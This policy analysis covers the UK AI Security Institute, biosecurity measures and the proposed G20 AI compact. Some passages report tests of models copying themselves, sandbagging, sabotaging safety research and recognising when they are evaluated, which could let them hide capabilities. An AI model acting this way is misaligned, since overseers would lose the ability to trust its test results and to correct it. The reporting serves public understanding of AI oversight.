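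*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the AI Security Institute, describes the institute's mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of AI safety, with tests that measure potentially risky capabilities. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the institute's findings help companies "make risk-aware deployment decisions", and regulators should respond to how people use AI instead of applying rigid rules to everything.

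### The new name

The Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, days after the Paris summit. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said testing was "not a barrier to market access" and argued that the new name matched what most people would expect such a body to do. He said its staff were scientists working on the most serious risks, including chemical and biological weapons, and that it was not their place to rule on free speech or decide what counted as bias.

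Kyle also announced that the institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's science organisation, to assess what frontier AI could do in dual-use science. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI.

Critics saw the renaming as a retreat. Meyer (2025) wrote in Fortune, in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, that the institute was no longer watching societal risks and no longer seemed to focus on AI escaping human control. He connected the change to a British effort to align with the Trump administration. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said the government appeared to be signalling that bias and discrimination were no longer a priority.

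The UK government replied that the institute's work "won't change", as Kyle put it in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, added that it had focused on security from the start. But the same press release ruled out a focus on bias, which the institute had previously covered and invited grant applications on. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias.

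The critics were wrong about loss of control. Kyle raised it in the Munich speech, calling the loss of oversight of advanced AI potentially "catastrophic". The Trends Report has a chapter on it, including tests of whether models can copy themselves or deliberately underperform. In April 2026 the institute published work on whether models would sabotage safety research, and in November 2026 it warned the Prime Minister that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

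Meyer's charge about societal risks was too broad. The institute's later research agenda includes societal resilience and human influence, and the institute has published studies of political persuasion and emotional dependence on chatbots. But bias is missing from the agenda's list of six risk areas, so Birtwistle had identified a real cut and Kyle's "won't change" was not quite true.

The evidence suggests that the renaming did not change the AI Security Institute's work on biology. The institute published its protocol-scoring method on 3 December 2024, ten weeks before the renaming, and used it again for the Trends Report a year later. The effect of the Dstl partnership is harder to judge because little of the dual-use work is public. Kyle told the Commons committee chair that the two bodies were already collaborating closely, so the announcement in Munich may have formalised an existing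 arrangement.

The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) sets out a wider programme, the National AI Biosecurity Initiative, which brings Dstl together with the public health and animal health agencies and a new non-profit laboratory. The government is putting £100 million into the laboratory, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million, largely in computing, model credits and access to their models. The laboratory will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and speeding up vaccines and treatments. Its announced remit does not include setting a threshold for AI models.

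## What is the UK asking other countries to agree now?

The UK is asking the other members of the G20, a forum of large economies that includes the United States and China, to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham made the request on 30 November 2026. He hopes to turn it into a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit in November 2027, during the UK's presidency of the group. His announcement deals with misuse by "bad actors" in half a sentence, does not mention biological weapons and sets no threshold.

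### How the request took shape

As Foreign Secretary, Yvette Cooper called for global rules on AI in July 2026. In September, Burnham, who had become prime minister that summer, said the UK would use its G20 presidency to seek a global agreement on AI, and he presented the country as an honest broker (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026).

In a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, explained why the UK needed other countries' cooperation. Narayan (2026) said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that capable models are increasingly "distributed openly", so no country can isolate itself from them. He did not connect this point to biology, but it matters a great deal there because once people have downloaded a model, its developer can no longer monitor what they ask about pathogens, and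 the UK cannot recall it by law. A limit on biological capability would therefore have to apply wherever developers release such models.

Narayan also used the factory inspectorate of 1833 to argue for expert institutions such as the AI Security Institute. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in mills, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. This is a good argument for building the capacity to test models before setting limits on them, but the institute, unlike the factory inspectors, has no legal limits to enforce.

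### The four guardrails

Burnham told the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, that nations must "draw a line in the sand" behind the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". His main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement.

This sounds like a red line, but it is still a principle. A government could not tell from a test result whether a company had crossed it. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails that give the principle some content:

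- **Control.** AI "does what we want", and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. This is aimed at models that act against their instructions. A model that helped a terrorist grow a pathogen might be following its instructions perfectly.
- **Transparency.** Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly. This could cover the results of biology tests, although publishing them in full might help an attacker.
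- **Independent checks.** Outside experts can check that developers are managing the risks. Biological testing would fit most naturally here, but the experts would need to know how much risk is too much.
- **AI for good.** The public can be confident that AI serves science and medicine and is "kept out of the hands of bad actors".

Burnham expanded on two of these in the hearing, according to *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), a transcript published by the MP Liam Byrne. He said that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies, and that developers should concentrate their models in the hands of good actors and not make them available to bad ones.

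The phrase "bad actors" is much less specific than the Seoul wording on non-state actors and chemical or biological weapons. It is also broader, since it could include fraudsters and hackers. To apply it, somebody must decide which models are too dangerous for general release and who may still use them. For biology, deciding which models are too dangerous would amount to setting a capability threshold, and the guardrails do not specify who would do this.

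The examples of misuse that Burnham gave MPs were about cyberattacks. He said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. An attack on the Department for Work and Pensions a few days earlier had also made the subject urgent.

### The institute's letter and its standards

The day before the hearing, the AI Security Institute had sent Burnham a briefing, which the government published as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). He read two passages from it to the committee. In the first, the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. In the second, they wrote that they were "highly uncertain" but believed that "AI capabilities could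 advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

Neither passage mentions biology, nor do the longer extracts in Faisal's *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (2026). In those extracts, the directors say there are "no known methods" for making a model consistently act as its developers intend. They also use a figure from Anthropic, which reported that AI had led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

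Faisal reports that when the institute evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model suspected in 85% of runs that it was being tested. This matters for biological misuse as well as loss of control, because a model that recognises a biology test could, in principle, hide what it can do. A score below a biological threshold would then be less reassuring, however carefully governments had chosen the threshold.

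The AI Security Institute began its work on standards on 12 October, the day of Narayan's speech. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute said that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks, especially as risks now emerge "during AI development itself". It proposed to work with companies on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards, and said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements".

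A technical standard could be useful for biology even if it set no limit. If it specified the tasks and the comparison group, two countries testing the same model would be more likely to get the same result, though they could still disagree about how to respond.

### From Miami to the Manchester Compact

The next step is the G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December, where the United States hands the presidency to the UK. The institute is due to publish details of new international standards beforehand. The Prime Minister's Office describes them as "for discussion", so countries are unlikely to agree on much there.

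The target for the Compact itself is the leaders' summit eleven months later, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Burnham accepted that the technology might move too fast for that timetable and that governments might have to start applying safeguards sooner. The wait is nearly twice the six months in which AI's share of Anthropic's research work rose so sharply.

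Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, says the UK's first task will be to win agreement on technical standards for developing advanced AI. Burnham is following the example of Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to chair the G20, who brought rich countries together to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crisis.

The comparison with Brown is encouraging in that the G20 backed minimum capital levels for banks after 2008. Specialists had worked out the levels, and national regulators then applied them. A biological threshold could follow the same route, with the institutes drafting a number and leaders endorsing it. But the G20 acted after banks had failed and governments had paid for the failures. AI-assisted biology has not caused a comparable loss, and specialists do not yet agree on what to measure.

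### Biological defences at home

The government's domestic measures on biology apply to materials, people and outbreaks, so they do not depend on an international threshold, which makes them easier to put in place.

In August 2026 the government set out a plan to control gene synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to order. The usual safeguard is for suppliers to screen orders, comparing the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checking who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA. These checks are the same whether the customer got the idea from a chatbot or a textbook, so they can catch someone who used a downloaded AI model that no company was monitoring.

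Screening DNA orders needs its own threshold for how closely an order must resemble a dangerous sequence before the supplier investigates. Biological design tools make this threshold harder to set, because they can propose proteins that work like known dangerous ones but have unfamiliar sequences. A determined customer may also look for a supplier in a country with weaker rules. So even this domestic control would work better with an international agreement, though that agreement would cover DNA orders rather than AI models.

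The head of MI5, the domestic security service, added a public warning on 13 October. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) had already listed headlines about terrorists' attempts to weaponise language models. MI5 investigates people, so it can act on evidence that someone intends to build a weapon without knowing how well their chatbot performs on biology tests. However, someone working alone with a downloaded model may leave few traces for an intelligence service to find.

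The AI Biosecurity Lab, announced on 24 October, is meant to limit the damage if prevention fails. Earlier detection and faster vaccines would help against a natural outbreak as well as an attack, so the lab does not need to establish whether AI was involved. The Cabinet Office says the lab will have a scientific advisory committee and work with the medicines regulator to prepare for health emergencies.

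OpenAI and Anthropic are each contributing up to £100 million of the headline figure of up to £300 million, largely in their own products. These could be very useful to biologists, but the laboratory can't use model credits to buy freezers or pay technicians, and the products probably cost the companies less to supply than their stated value.

The arrangement is a working example of Burnham's fourth guardrail. Selected scientists get powerful models for defensive work, under what the Cabinet Office calls "trusted access". The companies control that access and also decide which of their models are safe enough for everyone else.

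### Can the UK get an agreement?

The most obvious obstacle is still the need for both the United States and China to agree, which Krasodomski stresses in his article for the think tank Chatham House. The G20 includes China, which stayed out of the Seoul statement, but membership only brings the two governments into the discussion and does not ensure that they will agree.

The difficulties Enikos lists include American reservations, Chinese ambitions, divisions inside the British government and a very tight timetable. Its headline calls the plan a "coalition of the willing". A coalition would be easier to assemble than a consensus of the whole G20, but without either the United States or China it would exclude some of the world's leading AI developers.

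Burnham told MPs that the UK had no monopoly on wisdom and described his principles as the start of a conversation about "global guardrails". He said "guardrails" was President Trump's word, so everyone would be "talking the same language". He also offered other countries the institute's expertise. This conciliatory approach may well be the best way to keep Washington involved, but it also encourages general wording. A biological threshold would force governments to discuss specific AI abilities and how to respond to them, which they have avoided since Seoul.

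The institute's position is less secure than that offer implies. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, an article in *The House* magazine, Taylor (2026) asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose. Taylor credited it with keeping the UK in touch with the United States and China, but described it as treading a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

The underlying problem, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, is that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models. In September the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute got its access back after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri still think it is well placed to be an honest broker on technical questions, partly because it belongs to neither AI superpower.

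The government has replied by pointing to renewed access and more money. Narayan announced that the institute had resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026). The Budget then provided another £500 million, to be shared between testing frontier AI, cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. The money will pay for more testing, but it does not give the institute a right to see the next model. The September episode is the strongest practical objection to the UK's plan, because a country that can lose access at another government's request cannot promise to verify an international limit.

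As a long-term remedy, Narayan has suggested that the UK could use its experience in semiconductor design to develop AI verification, meaning technical ways of checking that AI systems comply with rules. These methods might eventually let governments check one another's compliance without relying on companies' goodwill, but they are at an early stage. A biological limit would also still need tests of what a model can do.

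Byrne told Burnham that the four principles echoed many of those in his parliamentary committee's report on AI safety, published two weeks earlier. But the guardrails do not close the first gap listed in that report, because they call for developers to manage risks and experts to check them without specifying which risks are acceptable.

Byrne also pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. He asked whether the companies would accept the new principles. Burnham replied that he had been speaking directly to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry now thought intervention was necessary. That is evidence of support for rules in general, but it does not commit any company to these principles. Even when security justifies redacting biology results,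 an independent checker would still need to see the full evidence.

In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive AI legislation, with obligations that depended on the risks of each system. The government responded on 20 November by stressing the role of existing specialist regulators. Ten days later, when MPs asked Burnham about an AI bill, he indicated that common international principles should come first. Narayan had promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary", but the government has not given a timetable for a dedicated bill, Business Quarter reported.

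The government is moving faster on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which will require essential services and other organisations it covers to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. Narayan has promised amendments on loss of control and on reporting serious AI incidents and near misses. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that the reporting rules would depend on which organisations they covered and how the government defined "frontier" and "incidents". Those definitions will determine whether a company has to report that its model gave a user dangerous biological instructions.
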